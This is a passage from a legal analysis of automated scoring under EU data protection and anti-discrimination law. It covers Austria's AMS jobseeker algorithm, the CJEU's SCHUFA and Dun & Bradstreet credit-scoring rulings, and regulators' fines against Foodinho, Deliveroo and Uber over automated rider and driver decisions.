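The authority's other argument was that AMAS made automated decisions, which Article 22 restricts. AMS's internal guidelines gave counsellors the final decision, but the authority pointed out that AMS could change those guidelines and that counsellors with less time for each interview might simply accept the score.

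In 2020 the Federal Administrative Court considered the guidelines sufficient. The guidelines told counsellors to discuss the score with the jobseeker, record any disagreement and then decide. In the court's view, the case did not cover whether counsellors followed them in practice.

In December 2023 the CJEU ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a score can itself be the automated decision if someone else's decision depends heavily on it. That answer was then no longer enough. Two weeks later the Supreme Administrative Court sent the AMS case back for a fresh review, as Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules Public Employment Service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025) notes, and the review found that AMS had not made automated decisions. IOE's *Austria*, a summary for employers, goes too far in presenting the Supreme Administrative Court's judgment as confirmation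 that it had.

In 2025 the Federal Administrative Court looked more closely at the counsellors' work and called their involvement "not merely formal, but rather substantive", as quoted by PPC Land. Counsellors always interviewed the jobseeker before assessing the person's chances. AMS had trained them to consider things the model left out, such as motivation, debts and housing, and they could see why someone had received a particular score. If they corrected a score, the system could not change it back. Managers could see how often each counsellor made corrections and step in if someone never did.

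These are good safeguards, but most of them show what counsellors were able to do, not how often they did it. When AMS compared early scores with counsellors' own assessments, the two disagreed in one case out of four. If counsellors had corrected far fewer scores than that in regular use, it would have suggested they were deferring to the computer. Compulsory use never began, so nobody could make that comparison.

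Counsellors also had less freedom to move a jobseeker into the low group, because AMS had designed an extra assessment, the "perspective check", for those cases. In staff training slides, AMS (2020) told counsellors that they made the decisions, except where a fixed rule applied or this check reached a different result. AMS had reason to be careful, because the counsellors in its comparison had made slightly more pessimistic predictions than the model. A human decision can therefore satisfy Article 22 and still be worse for a disadvantaged jobseeker than the score.

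### Why the courts did not examine discrimination

The authority based its ban on the lack of a legal basis and on Article 22, not on discrimination. A month earlier, its Dutch counterpart had treated discriminatory processing as a breach of the fairness principle. The Austrian authority's choice of grounds also limited the courts. In 2020 the Federal Administrative Court held that it could review only the violation the authority had found, not AMAS more generally. When the authority later warned of bias, it meant the counsellors' tendency to follow a computer, not unequal treatment of women or foreigners.

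The employment service act requires AMS to counteract discrimination against women and to give extra support to people from disadvantaged groups, so that they have as equal a chance as possible. The courts could have assessed the model against this duty. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof quoted the duty, but used the section containing it to show that the act described AMS's work precisely enough. The court was deciding whether AMS could process the data, so it did not have to check whether the model helped AMS fulfil the duty.

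An impact assessment could also have revealed the issue, but the same act declares that AMS's data processing meets the GDPR's conditions for doing without one. AMS told the ombud that it had commissioned no other prior study of the technology's effects because it did not consider the system a major change from its existing practice.

### What a new statute could change

Parliament could have ended most of the litigation by passing a law that named the model, its purpose and its data. This would have met the authority's demand for an explicit legal basis. It could also have made the argument about counsellors less important, since Article 22 allows automated decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. These could have included publishing all 96 formulas, reporting how often counsellors corrected the scores, and testing regularly for bias.

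The law could not have exempted AMS from EU rules on equal treatment, which cover vocational guidance and training as well as jobs. AMS described any unequal treatment as indirect and therefore open to justification. This is doubtful, because sex was an input and could put a man and a woman with otherwise identical records in different groups. If one of them lost support as a result, a court might well find direct discrimination, which EU law allows only in narrow cases. AMS would have had a better argument where the deduction gave women extra help, since EU law allows some measures that compensate for disadvantage.

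AMS would have had to justify withholding the expensive courses from older people in the low group. EU law lets states justify unequal treatment based on age in much the same way as indirect discrimination. Spending a limited budget effectively might be a legitimate aim, but given WIFO's findings, AMS would have struggled to show that favouring the middle group served that aim.

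## Credit scores and the right to an explanation

Austria's employment service published a formula for its scores, and the courts eventually accepted that its counsellors made the decisions. Credit agencies usually keep their formulas secret, and some lenders refuse almost everyone whose score is too low. In two judgments, the CJEU held that Article 22 of the GDPR covers scores used this way and that refused applicants have a right to an explanation. An explanation can show why one person's score was low, which is occasionally enough to prove discrimination, but not whether the model puts a whole group at a disadvantage.

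### When Article 22 applies

According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, a French law of January 1978 barred courts from assessing human behaviour by automated processing alone. The EU's 1995 directive generalised this rule, and Article 22 of the GDPR kept it and added an explicit reference to profiling. The article covers a decision only if it was made by automated processing alone and has legal or "similarly significant" consequences for the person concerned.

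Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has a legal effect under Article 22. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but Recital 71 gives the examples of a refused online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The word "solely" causes the most trouble in practice. In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities wrote in joint guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token review, so a decision still falls under Article 22 if an employee confirms every score.

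Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the CJEU reads it as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. The Court said so in December 2023 in the case of the German credit agency SCHUFA, which Noguera notes in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21* was its first ruling on the article. This reading helps people who do not know that a computer refused them.

A lender may still automate a decision under one of the three exceptions, for contracts, authorising laws and explicit consent. An authorising law must contain suitable safeguards, which the CJEU specified using Recital 71. The law must require sound statistical methods, steps to minimise errors, and measures to prevent discriminatory effects. It must also provide the rights to human intervention, to give one's point of view and to contest the decision, which apply under the other two exceptions as well.

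A recital cannot create a duty by itself, but the Court used one to interpret a condition in the article. A national law that authorised automated credit scoring without any protection against discrimination should therefore fail that condition. The Court did not extend this interpretation to lenders that rely on a contract or on consent. Lenders must comply with the principles of Article 5 and have a lawful basis under Article 6, whichever exception they use.

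### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA supplies banks and other businesses with information about people's creditworthiness. It calculates scores on the assumption that a person will probably behave as others with similar characteristics have. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the CJEU calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret.

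OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. It rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether Article 22 covers the calculation of a score.

SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The bank had an employee make the final decision. Noguera explains that companies had generally assumed this human step kept them outside Article 22. On that view, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

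The CJEU closed this gap by interpreting "decision" broadly enough to cover the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. The calculation was plainly automated profiling, and the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse applicants a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

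SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court found only one law that might authorise the scoring, a paragraph of Germany's data protection act. It had serious doubts about that paragraph, partly because it regulates the use of scores and not their calculation. The CJEU left the German judges to decide whether the paragraph was compatible with EU law, but warned that SCHUFA would be breaching the prohibition if it was not.

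The same paragraph limits what may go into a score. A scientifically recognised statistical method must show that the data are relevant to the predicted behaviour. A business may not use a score calculated only from address data, and if address data play any part, it must tell the person beforehand. A model that uses a postcode and one other variable can still comply. A German government bill of 2024 would have kept addresses out of credit scores, but it lapsed when parliament was dissolved.

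### When a person really decides

The judgment leaves out scores that lenders treat as one piece of information among several. Suppose 1,000 people with low scores from the same agency apply to each of two banks. Staff at one bank refuse 970 of them. Staff at the other also read payslips and account statements, and refuse 600. For the stricter bank the score clearly plays the determining role that the CJEU described. For the other it probably does not, although a low score still damages an applicant's chances. (The numbers are invented, and the Court set no percentage.)

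The agency has produced the score in the same way for both banks. Whether Article 22 applies depends on how each bank uses the score, which the agency may not know. The agency could ask the banks to promise not to rely too heavily on it, but busy loan officers may still do so.

If a person really makes the decision, the applicant can still ask for her data and have errors corrected, and both companies must still follow the data protection principles. But she loses the safeguards of Article 22 and possibly the explanation too. The GDPR expressly requires information about the logic only for automated decisions, though some lawyers read the words "at least" in that requirement as leaving room for a wider duty. A lender that wants to avoid explaining its scores therefore has a reason to involve its staff more, which may or may not make the decisions fairer.

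### What an explanation must contain

In the Austrian case, a mobile phone operator refused to give a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was in fact good. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority and then through several courts before the case reached the CJEU.

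The dispute was about the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the CJEU interpreted the phrase in light of the information's purpose, which is to let a person contest an automated decision. She can do so only if she understands the decision, so she has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the controller actually applied to her data. General information about how credit scoring works is not enough.

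The person scored must be able to understand which of her data the agency used, and how far different data would have changed the result. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough. By this standard, the coefficients that the Austrian employment service published would not have sufficed as an answer to a jobseeker, although one who knew some statistics could have learned more from them than from a short letter.

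Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU accepted that data protection is not an absolute right, but held that an agency that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. McCann FitzGerald's *Signposts From Luxembourg* (2026) explains that the same applies to information about other people. Neither the authority nor the court may automatically refuse the applicant all information.

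This improves on the SyRI case, in which the judges had to rule without seeing the risk models. A judge or regulator can now look at the weights even if the applicant cannot. But the procedure is meant to determine what one applicant may know. Neither the judge nor the regulator has to test the model for bias, though a regulator that notices something suspicious can open its own investigation.

An Austrian court applied the ruling on 28 May 2025, giving a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation, according to Rijo.

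### Credit checks in online shops

Another Austrian dispute may show how far these duties extend beyond loans. A consumer group is challenging an online retailer's automated credit risk scoring, and an Austrian court has asked the CJEU to clarify the scope of the rules on automated decisions (Westphal, *Scope of GDPR curbs on automated credit scoring set for EU top court review*, 24 November 2025). The answer could affect which payment options shops offer customers.

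When a shop refuses to let someone pay by invoice, it in practice refuses the sale to a customer who has no credit card and cannot pay before the goods arrive. The effect looks smaller than that of a refused loan because the shop usually still accepts a card or payment in advance. If the CJEU required a more serious effect, many everyday scores would fall outside Article 22, and the people who depend most on paying later would lose their right to an explanation.

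The case was apparently still pending in late 2026. Rijo's overview of 16 October discusses the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings but mentions no judgment in the retailer's case, and the CJEU usually takes about a year and a half to answer such questions.

### A refused applicant reads her explanation

Suppose a lender requires 600 points and a woman has 570. It refuses her automatically. She asks for an explanation and learns that two things lowered her score. Her postcode cost her 25 points compared with an average one, and her credit history of 14 months cost her 40 points compared with a history of five years. The explanation also has to show what would have happened with different data:

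| Change to her data | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 570 | Refused |
| Average postcode | 595 | Refused |
| Five-year credit history | 610 | Approved |
| Both | 635 | Approved |

She now knows that moving house would not have got her the loan, and that her credit history was decisive. If she finds that the agency lost three years of her records when she changed her surname, she can demand a correction. With the missing years included, she loses 5 points for her credit history instead of 40, and her score rises to 605.

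A person who disputes an entry in her credit file may have to prove the mistake. In *Deldits*, a case about the gender recorded by a national authority, the CJEU accepted that the authority may ask for "relevant and sufficient evidence" but not for proof of surgery, according to McCann FitzGerald. Old bank statements should be enough to correct a credit file.

The 14 months may be correct because she moved to the country 14 months ago. She then has nothing to correct, but she can contest the decision and ask a person to consider her ten years of repaying loans abroad. She can also argue that the lender does not need her postcode. The GDPR requires the lender to hear her and to give the reviewer a genuine role, but it does not list the grounds on which the reviewer must change the result. If the lender listens carefully and refuses her again, she has to show that it broke some other rule.

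She could claim compensation if the lender had unlawfully withheld the explanation. The CJEU ruled in 2025 that non-material damage can include fear or annoyance caused by a breach, as McCann FitzGerald notes. The sums may be small. In another case that year, the EU's General Court awarded €400 for an unlawful transfer of someone's data to the United States, and the parties appealed.

Both factors that lowered her score could be proxies for ethnic origin. Ethnic minorities may be concentrated in certain postcodes, and recent immigrants tend to have short credit histories. But her letter would be the same whether the lender approved 60% of majority applicants and 42% of minority applicants, or 60% of both, because it explains only her result and the approval rates depend on who else applied.

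Suppose half of minority applicants and a tenth of majority applicants live in postcodes that lower a credit score by 25 points. Postcode then lowers scores by an average of 12.5 points for minority applicants and 2.5 for majority applicants. To detect this difference, someone would need the postcode and ethnic origin of every applicant, or of a good sample, but an individual applicant has only her own postcode.

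Applicants can try to pool their credit reports. In 2018 the German campaign OpenSCHUFA collected more than 2,000 from volunteers. But volunteers are not a random sample of borrowers, and people who suspect that something is wrong with their score are probably more likely to take part. A campaign would also have to ask volunteers about their ethnic origin, which credit reports do not contain. Pooled reports can give a regulator a reason to investigate, but they are weak evidence of approval rates.

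### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute proposed a remedy in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argue that data protection law gives people a fair amount of control over the data they provide but much less over what companies infer from that data. An applicant refused credit can correct a wrong surname, but she cannot correct a score of 570 in the same way, because the score is a prediction and nobody can yet know whether she would have repaid.

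Their proposed right would apply to high-risk inferences. These are inferences that invade privacy or damage a person's reputation, or that are hard to verify and yet support important decisions. Before using such an inference, the company would have to disclose:

- why it is acceptable to draw the inference from these data;
- why the inference itself is acceptable and relevant for this purpose or decision;
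- whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

Afterwards, the person could challenge an inference as unreasonable. In the refused applicant's case, the lender could easily justify predicting repayment, since that is what it needs to know. But it would also have to explain why her postcode should count against her, even if the agency had recorded it correctly. Under the present rules, she can raise that question only indirectly, by disputing necessity or fairness.

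It is hard to define a "reasonable" inference. Suppose 6% of borrowers in an applicant's postcode default, compared with 4% elsewhere, and the difference is statistically reliable. A lender will call the inference reasonable because it improves the forecast. The applicant can reply that 94% of borrowers in her postcode repay. Statistics cannot settle this disagreement, so a regulator or judge would have to decide, for each disputed variable, how far a lender may judge an applicant by other people's behaviour. Critics of the fairness principle already object that it gives regulators this kind of power without a vote by any legislature.

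Legislatures can make some of these decisions themselves. The German rule on scoring already requires the data to be demonstrably relevant, and it bans scores based on addresses alone, which is a judgment about which data are acceptable. This suggests that parts of the proposal are workable, at least for a well-defined activity such as credit scoring. The proposal would be harder to apply to every company that infers something about its customers.

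The proposal would also do less to expose discrimination than it seems to. The lender could justify its use of the postcode, the credit history and the statistical method and still approve 60% of one group and 42% of the other. A regulator could interpret "statistically reliable" as requiring the lender to compare errors between groups. That would help, but the lender would need to know who belonged to each group, and a model can be equally accurate for two groups and still approve them at different rates. The right would give the refused applicant a better argument about her own case, but she would still need someone else to compare approval rates between groups.

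### The Svea Ekonomi case

A Finnish tribunal used discrimination law to decide a case on statistical credit scoring before the GDPR applied. In 2015 a man in rural Finland wanted to buy building materials online on credit. Svea Ekonomi, a Swedish finance company, refused him credit. He had no record of missed payments, and the company had not looked at his income. Its scoring system gave points for sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence, based on how people in each category had paid their debts. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers received fewer than speakers of Swedish, the country's other national language.

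Finland's non-discrimination ombudsman took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. In March 2018 the tribunal found direct discrimination on several grounds. The man would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The company had to assess his own ability to pay, and could not refuse him on the basis of how other people with his characteristics had behaved. The tribunal banned the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000, which the company would have to pay only if it ignored the ban.

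SCHUFA's scores also rest on the behaviour of comparable people, and the CJEU did not object to that. If the Finnish reasoning covered every characteristic, it would rule out credit scoring, since even a record of missed payments predicts future missed payments only because other people with such records have often failed to pay again. The Finnish objection makes most sense for characteristics that discrimination law protects. Finnish law protects more characteristics than the EU directives, which for goods and services cover sex and ethnic origin but not age, language or place of residence.

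Because sex and language were inputs, the tribunal only had to check whether changing one of them changed the result. It did not need approval rates for men and women. The CJEU later required the same comparison in explanations of automated decisions. If Svea Ekonomi had to explain such a refusal today, it would have to tell the man that he would have been granted credit if he were a woman, and he could take that explanation directly to the ombudsman.

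An explanation can expose direct discrimination very effectively, but it only hints at discrimination through proxies. A woman refused credit learns that her postcode mattered, but not which people that factor mostly affects. A company that knows it must explain its scores also has a strong reason to remove sex and language from the formula, and may well keep the postcode.

Later, in 2019, Finland's data protection ombudsman ordered the same company, Svea Ekonomi, to change a credit check that automatically rejected applicants above a certain age, since age alone does not show whether someone can pay. The company also had to tell applicants more about the logic of its decisions. The two Finnish bodies reached nearly the same conclusion, but the ombudsman did not have to find discrimination to do so.

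### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the wider GDPR reform. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the article would set out when companies may make automated decisions, instead of granting a right not to be subject to them. A company could also call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

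The CJEU's ruling in SCHUFA relied partly on the prohibition in principle, so replacing that prohibition with a list of permissions could weaken the ruling's reasoning even if the permitted cases stayed the same. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the change would weaken the article as a structural safeguard. The EU's data protection authorities also wanted to keep the prohibition.

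The change to necessity would probably matter more to a refused borrower. In the case about titles on French rail tickets, the CJEU held that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable. If the same test applies here, a bank whose staff can assess loan applications will struggle to show that it needs to automate the decisions. Under the Commission's wording, having those staff would no longer count against the bank. It would still have to provide a human review on request, but most refused borrowers do not ask for one.

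The member states have resisted part of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating position dated 22 June, restored the description of Article 22 as a right, with exceptions. But its explanatory recital kept the looser test of necessity, under which a company would have to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated systems but would not have to compare them with a human decision.

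White mentions no change to Article 22 in describing the position that the Council of the EU agreed in October 2026, so the June draft is still the clearest sign of what the governments want. If its wording becomes law, lenders will find it easier to automate decisions, and applicants will depend more on the explanation and the right to contest.

The reform could also make it harder to gather explanations as evidence. The Commission wanted to treat access requests as abusive if people made them for purposes other than protecting their data. This might have hindered a campaign that collected credit reports to look for discrimination. The June draft is narrower and requires the company to demonstrate an abusive intention, such as provoking a refusal in order to claim compensation. It also mentions requests meant to "adversely affect a judicial procedure", and a lender might try to use that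 wording against a claimant looking for evidence.

The United Kingdom has already relaxed its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with effect from 5 February 2026. Companies there may now generally automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, but tighter restrictions still apply to decisions that use special category data.

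## Uber drivers and Italian delivery riders

People who drive or deliver for an app have used data protection law more than most groups. They often know each other, whereas a refused borrower rarely knows anyone else the same lender has refused. Some belong to unions, and the app keeps scoring them for as long as they work. In August 2026, a complaint on behalf of French Uber drivers led to one of the largest fines under the GDPR. Most of the violations in these cases concern decisions that no person checked or explained. However, an Italian court used equality law when it found that a delivery company had discriminated.

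### How Foodinho ranked its riders

Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish delivery company Glovo, has its riders book time slots in advance and opens only as many places in each slot as it expects to need. In July 2019 inspectors from the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, visited the company on their own initiative. They learned that riders with a higher "excellence score" could see the calendar before the others. Foodinho held back some places for a second round open to everyone, but did not tell the authority how many.

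Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021) sets out how the score worked in 2019. By 2022 the weights varied by city, and those for Florence appear in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024):

| What counted | 2019 | Florence, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer ratings | 15% | 33% |
| Ratings from restaurants and shops | 5% | – |
| Working in high-demand hours | 35% | 17% |
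| Orders delivered | 10% | 45% |
| "Productivity", such as accepting an order within 30 seconds | 35% | – |
| Failing to turn up for a booked slot | – | 5% |

In 2019 Foodinho riders lost points for negative ratings but gained none for positive ones. When customers gave a thumbs-down, Foodinho asked why, and the score fell only if they said the courier was unprofessional or had not carried the goods properly. A late delivery did not count. "Unprofessional" is vague, so a customer who dislikes foreigners can use it more easily than a false claim that the food never arrived.

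### The authority's first decision

The Garante held that the score led to automated decisions under Article 22, because it determined who could get work. It accepted that Foodinho could rely on the exception for contracts, but the company then had to provide the safeguards that the exception requires. Foodinho pointed to its chat, email and help desk, but the Garante saw no evidence that riders could use these channels to challenge a decision, or that they knew they had the right to.

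Foodinho also did not regularly check whether its scores were accurate or take steps to minimise discriminatory effects. The authority treated this as part of the same violation and cited Recital 71. It applied the recital to a company that relied on a contract, which the CJEU did not do in the SCHUFA case.

Foodinho's other violations included informing riders poorly, allowing excessive access to their data, storing it for too long and failing to carry out an impact assessment. The company recorded riders' positions every 15 seconds and kept maps of their routes for about ten months, without following the Italian rules on monitoring workers. The €2.6 million fine, none of which went to the riders, came to about €139 for each of the 18,684 affected.

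The orders matter more for discrimination. The Garante Privacy told Foodinho to start checking the accuracy of its scores within 60 days and to finish within another 90. Foodinho also had to prevent "improper and discriminatory" uses of customer and business ratings, and to check for them again whenever it changed how the score used those ratings. The authority did not compare the scores of different groups of riders, so it established only a risk of discrimination and Foodinho's failure to look for it.

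### Deliveroo before the authority and in court

Six weeks later the authority fined Deliveroo €2.5 million over a system that covered about 8,000 riders. According to Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Deliveroo Italy s.r.l* (2021), riders booked their shifts on Mondays at 11:00, 15:00 or 17:00. Those who often worked on Friday, Saturday and Sunday evenings and reliably turned up for booked shifts could book earlier.

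Deliveroo argued that its British parent company alone determined how the system worked. The authority replied that the Italian company collected the riders' data and used the platform to run its deliveries, so it was a controller too. The violations were largely the same as Foodinho's, and so were the orders on errors and discriminatory feedback. Deliveroo said that it linked a customer's rating to the order and not to the rider, but the authority still required the check for discriminatory feedback.

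A court in Bologna had already ruled on Deliveroo's booking system. Three unions sued the company in December 2019 under Italy's decree on equal treatment at work, according to Tribunale di Bologna's *Ordinanza* (2021). The system scored riders on reliability and participation and gave the highest scorers first choice of sessions, according to IREL's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* (2020). Riders lost points for missing a booked session, whether they had overslept or were on strike.

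On 31 December 2020 the court found this to be indirect discrimination. Carinci, in *Tutela contro le discriminazioni e intelligenza artificiale nell'ordinamento italiano*, instead treats it as direct discrimination on union grounds. Fava explains that the system could penalise riders who stayed away to strike or for other reasons that deserved protection. Fernandez Sanchez (2021), in *Frank, el algoritmo consciente de Deliveroo*, includes sick riders among those at risk and calls the ruling the first in Europe in which a court questioned how an algorithm managed workers.

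The court ordered Deliveroo to publish the ruling on its website, publish an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*, and pay the unions €50,000, according to Bollettino ADAPT's *Algoritmi e lavoro tramite piattaforma digitale*. The dispute continued on appeal, and NIdiL CGIL's *Controvento. Manuale operativo Rider* (2026), a union manual, lists a December 2023 judgment of the Bologna appeal court among the rulings on algorithmic discrimination.

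Deliveroo's contract stated that riders who were available for the sessions they had booked could get preference later. From this, the judge could infer that riders who missed a session to strike could lose that preference, so the unions did not need Deliveroo's code or a comparison of thousands of scores. It would be much harder to show that customer ratings harm some groups, because no contract states that customers rate those groups lower.

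Data minimisation would not have solved the problem either. The system treated strikers like people who overslept because it ignored the reason for an absence. To make exceptions for strikes and illness, Deliveroo would have had to process more data, including data on health and union activity, which Article 9 protects. The less intrusive solution was to stop ranking riders by attendance. Deliveroo had dropped its priority booking system in November 2020, shortly before the ruling.

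### Foodinho's second decision

In October 2022 a Foodinho rider died after a road accident during a delivery in Florence. An employee closed his account, which the company said was to prevent anyone else from using it, and the system automatically sent the dead man a deactivation message. Press reports about the message led the Garante to investigate again.

By then the score had changed, but the main problem remained. Foodinho told the authority that riders could choose their slots freely, but its own figures showed that some slots in Rome and Milan filled up every day, so a rider with a low score could find the best hours gone. In November 2024 the authority again found that the company was making automated decisions without the safeguards of Article 22. Foodinho had not significantly changed how it handled riders' data since 2021, and this time the authority fined it €5 million.

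In Florence, customer ratings now counted for more than twice as much as in 2019, even though the authority had ordered Foodinho to check them for discriminatory use. Riders could complain about a rating, but they could not see which customer or order it came from, so a rider who suspected that a customer had marked him down for his accent could not easily argue the point.

A labour court in Palermo had already examined the same score. The Garante Privacy quotes its ruling of 17 November 2023, which declared three of the four criteria discriminatory under the decree that the unions had used in Bologna: the number of orders delivered, work in high-demand hours and failure to turn up. The high-demand hours were generally dinner time on Saturdays and Sundays, so a rider whose disability made evening work difficult would have lost points. The quoted passage does not mention the fourth criterion,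 customer ratings. The Garante cited the judgment as confirmation that riders needed safeguards, but did not itself make a finding of discrimination.

Two other violations in the 2024 decision did not require proof of discrimination. Foodinho's software gave every Italian rider a second rating, fixed at 4.5, which belonged to a business model that the company did not use in Italy. Foodinho learned about this rating only during the inspection. The rating put no group at a disadvantage, but storing it was unnecessary and so breached data minimisation. Foodinho also used facial recognition to confirm riders' identities. The authority banned this practice because no Italian law allowed it. It also noted that the company had suspended the practice for more than seven months and still delivered food, which suggested that it was not indispensable.

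The 2024 orders were more specific about human review. Foodinho had to train its operators and let them ignore the algorithm's result when appropriate. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) reports that the company also had to check again for errors and discriminatory uses of ratings. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, Foodinho did not intend to contest the measures and would pay the reduced fine for companies that settle. It received another 90 days to comply. Given what happened after 2021, the authority will have to verify that the checks take place.

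### Uber drivers ask for their data

The Italian authority learned how the scores worked by inspecting the companies, whereas Uber drivers used their own right of access. Six of them asked for their personal data and for information on how Uber's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. Drivers for Ola, an Indian competitor, brought a similar case. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld claims by the drivers in 2023 and ordered both companies to hand over specified data and meaningful information about certain automated systems.

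In a related case, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to deactivate their accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. Three of them won on the question of human involvement, because Uber had to show more than that an employee had taken part in the process. It had not heard their side, and it could not show that its reviewers had enough information or authority to change the result.

The Austrian court later considered much the same question about the employment service's counsellors and reached the opposite conclusion, partly because the counsellors interviewed every jobseeker, whereas Uber had not spoken to the drivers.

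Access requests are more useful when drivers combine the data they receive. One driver's file contains only her own ratings and suspensions, but with a few hundred files, a union could see whether drivers with similar records were treated differently. Members who explicitly consented could add their ethnic origin. The sample would have the same weakness as the credit reports that German volunteers donated, since drivers with a grievance are more likely to take part. But a union can recruit drivers who have had no trouble and ask both groups the same questions.

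### The fine of 2026

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights organisation, complained to the CNIL on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. Because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, the investigation was led by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the regulator in the childcare benefits scandal. It had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for transferring data outside the EU, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced a further fine of €824,990,000. Only Meta had received a larger GDPR fine, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

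From 2018 to 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged suspected fraud or when their customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. According to the CNIL, there was a "complete absence of human intervention", and drivers could not earn anything through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber broke Article 22's ban on fully automated decisions and gave drivers less information about these decisions than Article 13 requires. Uber has since stopped both violations. It has appealed, and as of October 2026 no court had given a final decision.

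Neither regulator's summary contains a finding of discrimination or compares drivers by ethnic origin, nationality or any other characteristic. Anyone who cites the case as proof that Uber's system was racist is claiming more than the regulators did.

Uber's €825 million fine reflects the size of the company. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, gives Uber's worldwide turnover as about €44.5 billion, which allows a maximum fine of roughly €1.78 billion. The actual fine is about 46% of that maximum and 300 times the €2.75 million that the same authority imposed over the childcare benefits office, where it did find discrimination. The authority did not publish how many drivers the software had deactivated, or how much of the fine was for each violation.

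The Dutch and Italian authorities also approached Article 22 differently. The Italian Garante accepted that a delivery company could automate its decisions for the purposes of a contract, as long as riders could have a person review them. The Dutch authority found that Uber had broken the article's prohibition on solely automated decisions. Rijo quotes its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that a person should have looked at the decisions first. Human review beforehand would protect drivers better than a right to complain afterwards, since a suspended driver loses income while waiting for an answer. It is unclear from the summaries why Uber could not use the contract exception, so the appeal may have to settle how far the two approaches differ.

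### How a customer's prejudice can close an account

The Uber case is indirectly connected to discrimination. An employer who dismissed a driver because passengers disliked his ethnic origin would be discriminating. If passengers express the same dislike through low ratings, and software closes the accounts of drivers with low ratings, the driver loses his work in much the same way. This can happen even if the software has no data on ethnic origin.

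Small differences in ratings can have large effects. Suppose a platform deactivates drivers whose average rating falls below 4.60. Drivers from the majority average 4.80, and drivers from a minority average 4.75 because a few passengers take off stars for an accent. In both groups, individual drivers' averages follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.10. About 2.3% of majority drivers then fall below the limit, compared with 6.7% of minority drivers. A gap of 0.05 stars has almost tripled the risk of losing the account. (These numbers are invented, and the regulators' summaries do not give Uber's real threshold.)

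Foodinho had no such threshold in its excellence score, but it magnified small differences in another way. It stretched each component so that the lowest value in a city became 0 and the highest became 5:

stretched value = 5 × (rider's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

If customer ratings in a city range from 4 to 5, a rider with 4.6 gets 3.0 and a rider with 4.5 gets 2.5, so the gap between them grows from 0.1 to 0.5. With the Florence weight of 33%, that gap becomes about 0.17 points in the total score, which Foodinho then stretched again.

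A rider could argue that this is indirect discrimination, but he would first need evidence that customers rate his group lower for the same work. The Garante's order to check ratings for discriminatory use could produce that evidence, but it does not require Foodinho to publish the results. Foodinho would also need information on riders' ethnic origin, or a reasonable estimate of it, to do the check properly.

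### Does human review catch it?

A reviewer can catch some of this prejudice. She may notice that a passenger left a racist comment, or that three bad ratings came from the same group of drunk customers. She can also ask the driver for his version before closing the account. In fraud cases, she may find that a faulty GPS signal made a real trip look fake.

It is less clear how often reviewers overrule such systems. The best figures in these cases come from Foodinho, which commissioned an expert report to show that people were involved. The experts found 198 manual changes to scores and slots across Italy in seven days. Foodinho had 36,545 riders who had made at least one delivery since January 2022, so even if every change concerned a different rider, only about 0.5% of them were affected. The share among riders who worked that week was probably somewhat higher, since not all 36,545 will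 have worked. The authority considered the number of changes far too small to show that people controlled the system, and added that changing a few scores afterwards is different from deciding them.

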